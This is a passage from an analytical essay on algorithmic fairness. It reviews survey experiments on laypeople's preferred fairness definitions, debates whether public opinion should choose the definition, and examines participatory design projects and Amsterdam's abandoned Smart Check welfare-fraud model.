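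Participants chose the equal-impact algorithm in 53.5% of cases. They chose it 65% of the time when it reduced accuracy by five points, 56% at ten points and 39% at twenty. They also chose it more often when the other algorithm treated the disadvantaged group worse, with support rising from 47% when members of that group were 5% more likely to be misclassified to 61% when they were 20% more likely. Raising the stakes from moderate to severe added only three points, and scarcity of the loans or other benefits made no difference.

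It is hard to know what participants understood by "20% more likely to be misclassified", since that could mean an error rate of 12% instead of 10%, or 30% instead of 10%. The researchers had similar doubts and ran a second experiment with 594 people, using counts. In one version, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly refused loans to 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women. The equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups, so it satisfied equal opportunity. The first algorithm was right about 90 applicants in 100, and the accuracy of the second varied:

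| Accuracy of the equal impact algorithm | 88% | 85% | 80% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that a participant chose it | 83% | 68% | 38% | 15% |
| Unqualified applicants it would approve, if half of all applicants are qualified | 9% | 15% | 25% | 35% |

The last row follows from the other figures. If there are as many qualified men as qualified women, both algorithms reject 15% of qualified applicants overall, so any loss of accuracy must come from approving more people who will not repay. The equal treatment algorithm would approve 5% of these people. Participants therefore abandoned equal opportunity as it became more expensive for the bank, although the number of qualified applicants rejected did not rise. They could have worked this out from the rate of wrongful refusals, which stayed at 15%, but many may have looked mainly at overall accuracy.

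Participants were again more likely to choose equal impact when the gap was larger. The estimated chance of choosing it was 29% when the rates of wrongful refusal differed by four percentage points, 50% at ten points and 73% at twenty. Participants had also read that historical bias in the data might have caused the gap, which could have made them keener to remove it than the participants in the cancer study were.

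Bansak and Paulson (2024) found much weaker concern about a gap in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*. In their experiment, about 9,000 Americans chose between pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, who decided on pretrial release or bank loans. In the pretrial version, participants saw a crime rate for defendants released by mistake and the shares of white and minority defendants wrongly held in jail. The researchers treated the difference between these two shares as unfairness.

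People were 1.1 percentage points less likely to choose a decision-maker for each one-point rise in the crime rate. The drop was 0.8 points for each one-point rise in the wrongful detention rate for minority defendants, 0.6 points for the same rise for white defendants, and only 0.2 points for each one-point increase in the gap between the two rates. Eliminating a 20-point gap mattered to people about as much as lowering both rates by three points.

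These weights imply that most people would not make one group worse off just to achieve equality. Suppose one judge wrongly detains 20% of each group, while another wrongly detains 10% of white defendants and 20% of minority defendants. If each were paired with a typical alternative, people would choose the second judge about four percentage points more often than the first, despite the gap between groups, because fewer innocent people go to jail. They would choose a judge who wrongly detains 20% of white defendants and 10% of minority defendants even more often.

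Participants may have given the gap little weight partly because the display required them to do the subtraction themselves. But people with college degrees and people who took longer over the survey gave it no more weight than others did. The researchers' definition of unfairness probably matters more, because it treats a gap that harms white defendants the same as one that harms minority defendants. Someone who worries only about gaps that harm minorities will show it mainly by giving more weight to mistakes about minorities, as participants did on average. This difference was particularly large among Democrats and non-white participants, and absent among Republicans.

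When Bansak and Paulson asked directly about priorities, 26% of people in the pretrial version chose fairness and 20% chose a low rate of wrongful detention, but in their choices people gave more weight to a low rate of wrongful detention than to fairness. Some may have felt that fairness was the right answer, or may have supported it sincerely until they saw what they would have to give up.

### Politics and group membership

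Americans disagree much more about whether to favour disadvantaged groups than about whether to treat groups alike. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) described one of three algorithms to most of their 1,193 participants. The affirmative algorithm was more likely to recommend people from groups that had suffered discrimination than similar people from other groups. The discriminatory one favoured historically privileged groups in the same way, and the fair one was equally likely to recommend people whatever their group. The rest of the participants were not told whom the algorithm favoured. The descriptions named no groups and did not use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory".

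For both job interviews and bail, participants rated the fair algorithm highest, whatever their politics or race. In hiring, liberals rated the affirmative algorithm about as well as the fair one, while conservatives rated it as badly as the discriminatory one. For bail, race made a clearer difference than politics, and non-white participants rated the affirmative algorithm higher than white participants did. On average, participants rated the affirmative algorithm better than the discriminatory one in hiring but no better for bail.

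Participants' agreement about the fair algorithm may partly reflect the wording, because they could have taken "equally likely" to mean either equal selection rates or equal chances for people with the same qualifications.

Lima and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about who is marginalized. About 82% of participants named racial minorities, 23% named women or men, and 16% named people on low incomes. In the hiring study, liberals were more likely to name each of these groups, and in the bail study, white participants were less likely to name racial minorities. This explanation is plausible, although politics could affect people's beliefs and their ratings separately. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust did not change how they judged the algorithms, perhaps because two paragraphs from a researcher are too little to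 change what people already believe about their country.

Mourali and colleagues found a similar political divide over equal impact. In their first experiment, the chance of choosing it was 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. But in all three groups, choices also depended on how much accuracy was lost. Democrats preferred the more accurate algorithm when equal impact reduced accuracy by 20 points, and Republicans were evenly split when it reduced accuracy by only five.

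Self-interest may also play a part. In the first experiment, where women were the disadvantaged group in about a third of the cases, the figures were 62% for women and 49% for men. In the second, where women were always the disadvantaged group, the figures were 60% for women and 36% for men. The experiments used different samples, so the larger gap in the second is only suggestive, but it fits the finding that people are more accepting of neutral rules that do not harm their own group.

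### Benefit and desert

People's judgements may also change when they have to say who benefits from a decision and who deserves to. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested this with 109 science and engineering students in Zurich. In their scenario, an employment agency used an algorithm to pick unemployed people for job coaching. Each student saw how many white and Black job seekers the algorithm had classified correctly and incorrectly, and chose one of four criteria for judging its fairness.

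Half of the students chose directly from the list. The rest answered two questions that led them to a criterion. One was who gains from the algorithm's decisions: everyone who receives coaching, only those who then find a job, or everyone the algorithm classifies correctly. The other was whether people deserve coaching only if they would find a job afterwards, because coaching anyone else wastes money.

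| What should be equal in both groups | Reported gap | Chosen from the list (54 students) | Chosen through the questions (55 students) | Fairness rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 points | 19 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Selection rates | 21 points | 14 | 8 | 3.0 |
| True positive rates (equal opportunity) | 9 points | 17 | 31 | 3.4 |
| Share of the whole group who are coached and find a job | 23 points | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |

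Equal opportunity rose from 31% of choices to 56% (31 of 55), but this is not strong evidence that thinking about desert leads people to it, because the questions made the result likely. Anyone who tied desert to finding a job ended up with equal opportunity, whatever they had said about who gains. Students who answered at random would have reached it half the time, and 56% is not significantly more than that. The better conclusion is that these students were divided over whether a person who would not find a job still deserves coaching.

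After choosing a criterion, the students calculated the gap between white and Black job seekers under it and rated the fairness of the algorithm's decisions. They gave lower ratings when the gap was larger. Kandul and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap matters and the choice of criterion does not. Their design cannot separate the two effects, because each criterion always came with the same gap. Students who chose accuracy might also have been more lenient whatever the gap.

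The reported percentages cannot all be right either. According to the paper, 69% of white job seekers received coaching and found a job, and this group was 78% of those who could have found one. So only about 12% of white job seekers could not have found a job. But the paper also reports a selection rate of 88%, which would mean that 19% received coaching and did not find a job.

### A rule that might explain the pattern

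Many of these results would make sense if people wanted equal chances for those who are equally deserving, and treated a gap in selection rates as evidence that something had gone wrong. If so, a good explanation for the gap could remove their suspicion.

A calculation shows how such suspicion could work. Suppose that before seeing Tool 2's shortlist, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the tool is biased. They expect a gap this large from four in five biased tools but only one in five unbiased ones. Seeing the gap should then raise their estimate to 50%. If they learn from a reliable test that 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, they should expect a similar gap from an unbiased tool too, and most of their suspicion should disappear. Someone who doubts the test, or thinks an employer is responsible for the difference in qualifications, will remain suspicious.

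The Maastricht students' answers fit the first half of the hypothesis well. They accepted very unequal chances based on effort but rejected the same chances based on skin colour. The die fits too, since it gives equal chances to people with equal claims. So do the near-universal approval of Lima and colleagues' fair algorithm and the insistence that a man and a woman who both perform surgery are equally likely to be doctors. The finding that a strong justification makes people more willing to accept a rule that excludes more members of one group supports the second half. The second half would also explain why most participants in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment objected to unequal totals, provided they had not worked out how many people in each group would actually reoffend.

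Different beliefs about discrimination only partly explain the political differences. People who hold different beliefs should draw different conclusions from the same gap, but participants in Mourali and colleagues' second experiment had little left to infer. They knew that one algorithm rejected a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, and Republicans were still much less likely than Democrats to choose the alternative.

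In that experiment, people who agreed more strongly that rewards should follow effort and contribution were less likely to choose the algorithm that gave equally qualified men and women the same chance. This is a more serious difficulty, because they should have been the keenest to choose it. They may have thought that equal chances means judging everyone by the same procedure without looking at sex, even if the procedure is worse at recognizing qualified women. If so, people who agree that equally deserving applicants should have equal chances can mean different things by it.

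The cancer study is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Patients with cancer equally deserve a correct diagnosis whatever their race, so participants should have preferred the system that was 88% accurate for both races. The contrast between doctors and butchers doesn't fit the hypothesis either, unless people think equal judgements matter more in prestigious jobs.

The effect of accuracy on these judgements is a smaller problem. People who give up equal chances to avoid losing ten points of accuracy may still value equal chances, but not as an absolute requirement. The same is true of Bansak and Paulson's participants, who cared about both how many innocent people went to jail and how evenly the mistakes were distributed.

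A version of the hypothesis that allowed for such costs, and for different views of what people deserve, would come close to fair equality of chances, which leaves open what justifies a difference. But if researchers could decide after the experiment that participants must have had effort, need or past discrimination in mind, no result could prove the hypothesis wrong. The split among Kandul and colleagues' students shows that researchers cannot assume what people count as desert, so they would have to ask beforehand.

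The hypothesis would be hard to defend if people accepted that 60% of group A and 30% of group B could do the job, thought the difference had an innocent cause, and still objected to Tool 2's shortlist. The racial liberals in Tetlock and colleagues' experiments come closest, since they rejected the insurer's figures whether or not they were true. But a homeowner has done nothing to deserve a higher premium when fires are common nearby, whereas an employer can point to an applicant's own inability to do the job.

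## Whether lay judgements should decide the definition

Even if researchers established what most people mean by a fair selection tool, an employer choosing between the three tools would still need a reason to follow them. One argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Selection tools affect the public, or some part of it.
2. Experts in statistics know how the definitions work but have no special authority over values.
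3. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect tool can satisfy every definition, so somebody has to choose.
4. The right definition for a setting is therefore the one that matches people's idea of fairness there.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, come close to this argument. They conclude that algorithms should embody the community's own notions of fairness, citing the conflicts between definitions and evidence that groups believe in different principles. In an earlier study of how to share out tasks, for example, some groups wanted a random allocation, while others wanted everyone's preferences satisfied to a similar degree. As a practical reason, they also cite Boston, which never adopted an algorithm for setting school start times because the algorithm ignored things that mattered to families and schools. Its designers had meant it to reduce racial disparities.

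### Testing the premises

The first premise is true, but a tool rarely affects everyone equally. The people who may be rejected, investigated or detained because of it are often a small part of the public, so a national survey mostly records the views of everyone else.

The second premise is true of values, but choosing a definition also involves facts. Which definition makes sense can depend on whether arrest records are reliable or whether a gap in base rates is real, and experts know more about such things. Experts' lack of authority on values also does not show that the majority has it. Finally, a survey taken before people hear the arguments would miss how those arguments can change their minds. Someone who thinks equal false positive rates are obviously fair may reconsider after hearing Long's example of the teacher with two classes.

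The third premise leaves out some options. An institution can also try to reduce the conflict, for example with better information, or decide not to use a tool at all. A survey that offers only a list of definitions excludes these options.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because describing people's opinions cannot establish what is fair. If most people in a town thought that members of one religion deserved fewer jobs, a hiring tool that followed their view would still be unfair.

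Defenders can reply that the public's view makes a choice of definition legitimate, even if it doesn't make it correct. People who lose a vote may think the new law unjust and still accept that the government had the right to pass it. This is a good reply, and closer to what Lee and colleagues have in mind, but it supports only the more modest conclusion that the people affected have a strong claim to choose among definitions when moral argument leaves several open. A survey is also a poor way to make that choice, since respondents don't know they are deciding anything and hear no objections to their answers.

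### Majorities and wording

A vote can also go against the people with the most at stake. In the second experiment by Mourali and colleagues, women had a 60% chance of choosing the algorithm that gave equally qualified men and women the same chance of a loan, compared with 36% for men. That algorithm would lose a vote with 48% support if women made up half of the voters, and with 41% if they made up a fifth.

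An institution can protect minorities by counting each group's votes separately, or by protecting some claims regardless of the vote, as discrimination law does. But somebody has to decide which claims to protect, and that decision cannot depend on the majority's view. Experts can ignore a minority too, often with less publicity.

Another difficulty is that people's answers depend on whether they judge results or rules, so an employer could get the answer it wanted by choosing the format. A person's first answer may not be their considered view, and answers may become more stable after people have discussed the question and judged many cases, but the method still matters. Lee and colleagues gave people a year to form their views, and they acknowledge that the way they asked may have influenced the answers.

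### Counting only those who understand

People may also endorse a rule they have misunderstood. Comprehension was poor in Saha and colleagues' surveys, so an employer who adopted the most popular rule could be choosing one that its supporters would reject if they understood it.

A possible remedy is to give more weight to people who do well on a comprehension test. Sasaki and colleagues used an extreme version in their research, basing their results only on the people who passed. If an institution did the same to set policy, it would shift influence towards educated people. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants have a degree, and 60% of them pass the test, compared with 30% of the others. Then 180 graduates and 210 others pass, so the graduates' share of the vote rises from 30% to 46%. In welfare or criminal justice, this could exclude many of the people whom the decisions affect most.

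The institution could correct the proportions by counting each graduate who passed as 1.67 people and everyone else who passed as 3.33. But the 210 people without degrees who passed would then represent the 490 who failed, and the two groups might disagree, since people who understand a rule better tend to like it less. The test may also measure the wrong kind of knowledge, since someone who can't work out a false negative rate may know better than a statistician what a needless investigation is like.

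It seems better to use the test to judge the explanation. If many people fail, the institution can rewrite the explanation, show the numbers of people in each group, and test again before asking for anyone's preference. Verheyden and colleagues note that earlier tools for non-specialists relied on people understanding the definitions but did not test whether they did. The institution can ask people who still fail to judge particular cases and consequences instead.

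### Negotiating a definition

One of those earlier tools was part of EARN Fairness ("explain, ask, review, negotiate"). Luo and colleagues tried it with 18 lay people, whose average age was 28, using a credit-rating model.

Each participant first spent an hour alone with a researcher, exploring eight definitions, ranking their favourite three and saying how large a gap between groups they would tolerate. Seven put conditional parity first, six counterfactual fairness and five "consistency", which requires similar people to get similar results. Equal opportunity and equalized odds got one first-place vote each, and nobody put equal selection rates first. Two people had joint favourites. On average, participants would accept a gap of about nine percentage points, but answers ranged from zero to 30.

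The researchers then formed three teams, deliberately mixing people with different preferences, and asked each to agree unanimously on a definition:

- Team 1 eliminated the less popular definitions by majority vote, then split three to three between conditional parity and counterfactual fairness. It agreed to apply conditional parity first and to use counterfactual fairness when somebody complained.
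- In Team 2, everyone explained their choices and nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed, because the team would accept only a unanimous result. It eventually put conditional parity first, followed by both counterfactual fairness and consistency.
- Team 3 held a debate, which two people dominated. It put counterfactual fairness first and conditional parity second.

All three teams therefore reached agreement by combining definitions, but they did not have to check whether a lender could satisfy the combination. Suppose women have less in savings than men with the same kind of job, and a model uses savings but ignores sex. The model passes the counterfactual test, because changing the sex on an application makes no difference. But it fails conditional parity by job, because within each kind of job it gives a good rating to a smaller share of women than men. The lender could fix this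 with a lower threshold for women, but the model would then fail the counterfactual test. Presumably, Teams 1 and 2 would accept the lower threshold and Team 3 would reject it.

The method of counting matters too. Luo and colleagues calculate that if a first choice earned three points, a second two and a third one, conditional parity would win with 36 points, against 23 for consistency and 21 for counterfactual fairness. Yet every negotiated agreement included counterfactual fairness, and one ranked it first. The study shows that lay people can negotiate a compromise, but with only 18 participants and no real loans at stake, it does not show that another 18 would reach a similar one.

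### Models that vote

Lee and colleagues asked people to judge cases instead of definitions. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Giving more to the neediest would make the system more equitable, but some volunteers would have to drive further.

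The 23 participants were three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. They helped to build an algorithm in four steps:

1. Each person repeatedly chose between two possible recipients that differed in, for example, local poverty, distance from the donor and time since the last donation. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each factor.
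2. People who wanted more control also wrote their own scoring rule. They then compared the two models' decisions and kept the one that better reflected their views.
3. For each donation, everyone's model ranks all the possible recipients. If there are m of them, a model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero. This is called the Borda rule.
4. The software adds up the points and recommends the highest scorers to a member of staff, showing how each group of participants ranked them on average.

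The Borda rule can favour a compromise over the majority's first choice. Suppose three models rank a pantry first, a shelter second and a school club third, while two rank the shelter first, the club second and the pantry third. With two points for first place and one for second, the shelter wins with 7 points to the pantry's 6 and the club's 2, although three of the five models rank the pantry first. The rule gives a minority some influence but does not guarantee that the minority's interests are protected.

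When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants also trusted it and considered it fair. However, food donations have no equivalent of a qualified or unqualified applicant, so nobody had to choose between equal opportunity and predictive parity. In hiring, people's models could score applicants the same way and still produce unequal error rates.

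The people who ate the food did not take part either. Lee and colleagues thought these recipients knew too little about the delivery process and had no contact details for them, so charity staff represented their interests. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who gave their education had at least a bachelor's degree. Relying on volunteers can therefore favour educated people even without a comprehension test.

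Participants can also have a much smaller role than building the algorithm. In Amsterdam, they gave advice that the city could ignore. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of current practice, finds many approaches with no shared principles.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate further. Caseworkers already made this decision, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a needless investigation can be distressing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not sex or nationality.

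According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number of people in the group. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected a version of predictive parity because it thought that measure put too much weight on the efficiency of the predictions.

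The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which divides the same number by only those people who should not have been flagged. Tool 1 has a false positive rate of 20% in both groups of the running example, but its false positive share is 8% in group A and 14% in group B. Lighthouse Reports published both measures for the first version of Smart Check:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
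|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating, although the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. With those base rates, reducing the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7% would divide the burden equally between the groups, as the city's definition requires, but would still leave non-Dutch applicants with a false positive rate of 34%. A non-Dutch applicant who had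 done nothing wrong would still be more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong.

The city reduced the gap by changing how much each past case counted in training. For example, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities whose applications had been worth investigating, and more to those whose applications had not been. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, but the two groups then differed more in the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong, and full-time parents fared worse compared with other applicants. Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, because a better model can sometimes reduce several gaps at once.

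Meanwhile, the city had consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, lists three objections:

- Variables such as year of birth would make the model discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications was disproportionate.
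- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. Its website says that citizen participation "played a crucial role". The council had asked the city to abandon the model rather than improve it, so it might disagree. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that this council stopped engaging with the project after six months, and that the elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023.

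None of the Participation Council's objections were about whether to use false positive shares or another measure. This is a problem for the argument from public opinion if people can only choose a definition. Welfare recipients clearly thought it would be fair for the city not to use the model at all. The city did not have to give them a veto, because other residents pay for welfare and caseworkers make mistakes too. But before a city claims that recipients support its definition, it has to ask them whether they want the model.

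In the pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. It also found that investigations rose and that the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. According to the city's site, however, the model appeared to outperform the old method, false positives fell and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it published the underlying data, while the city's summary gives no figures.

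The city may have been right that the evidence of bias was inconclusive, but the pilot could not show that the model was free of bias either. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of applicants, the same relative difference would be barely statistically significant.

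In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

Caseworkers are again choosing whom to investigate. While developing Smart Check, the city tested caseworkers' decisions and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that Amsterdam promised a study of human bias in its welfare system but has postponed it several times.
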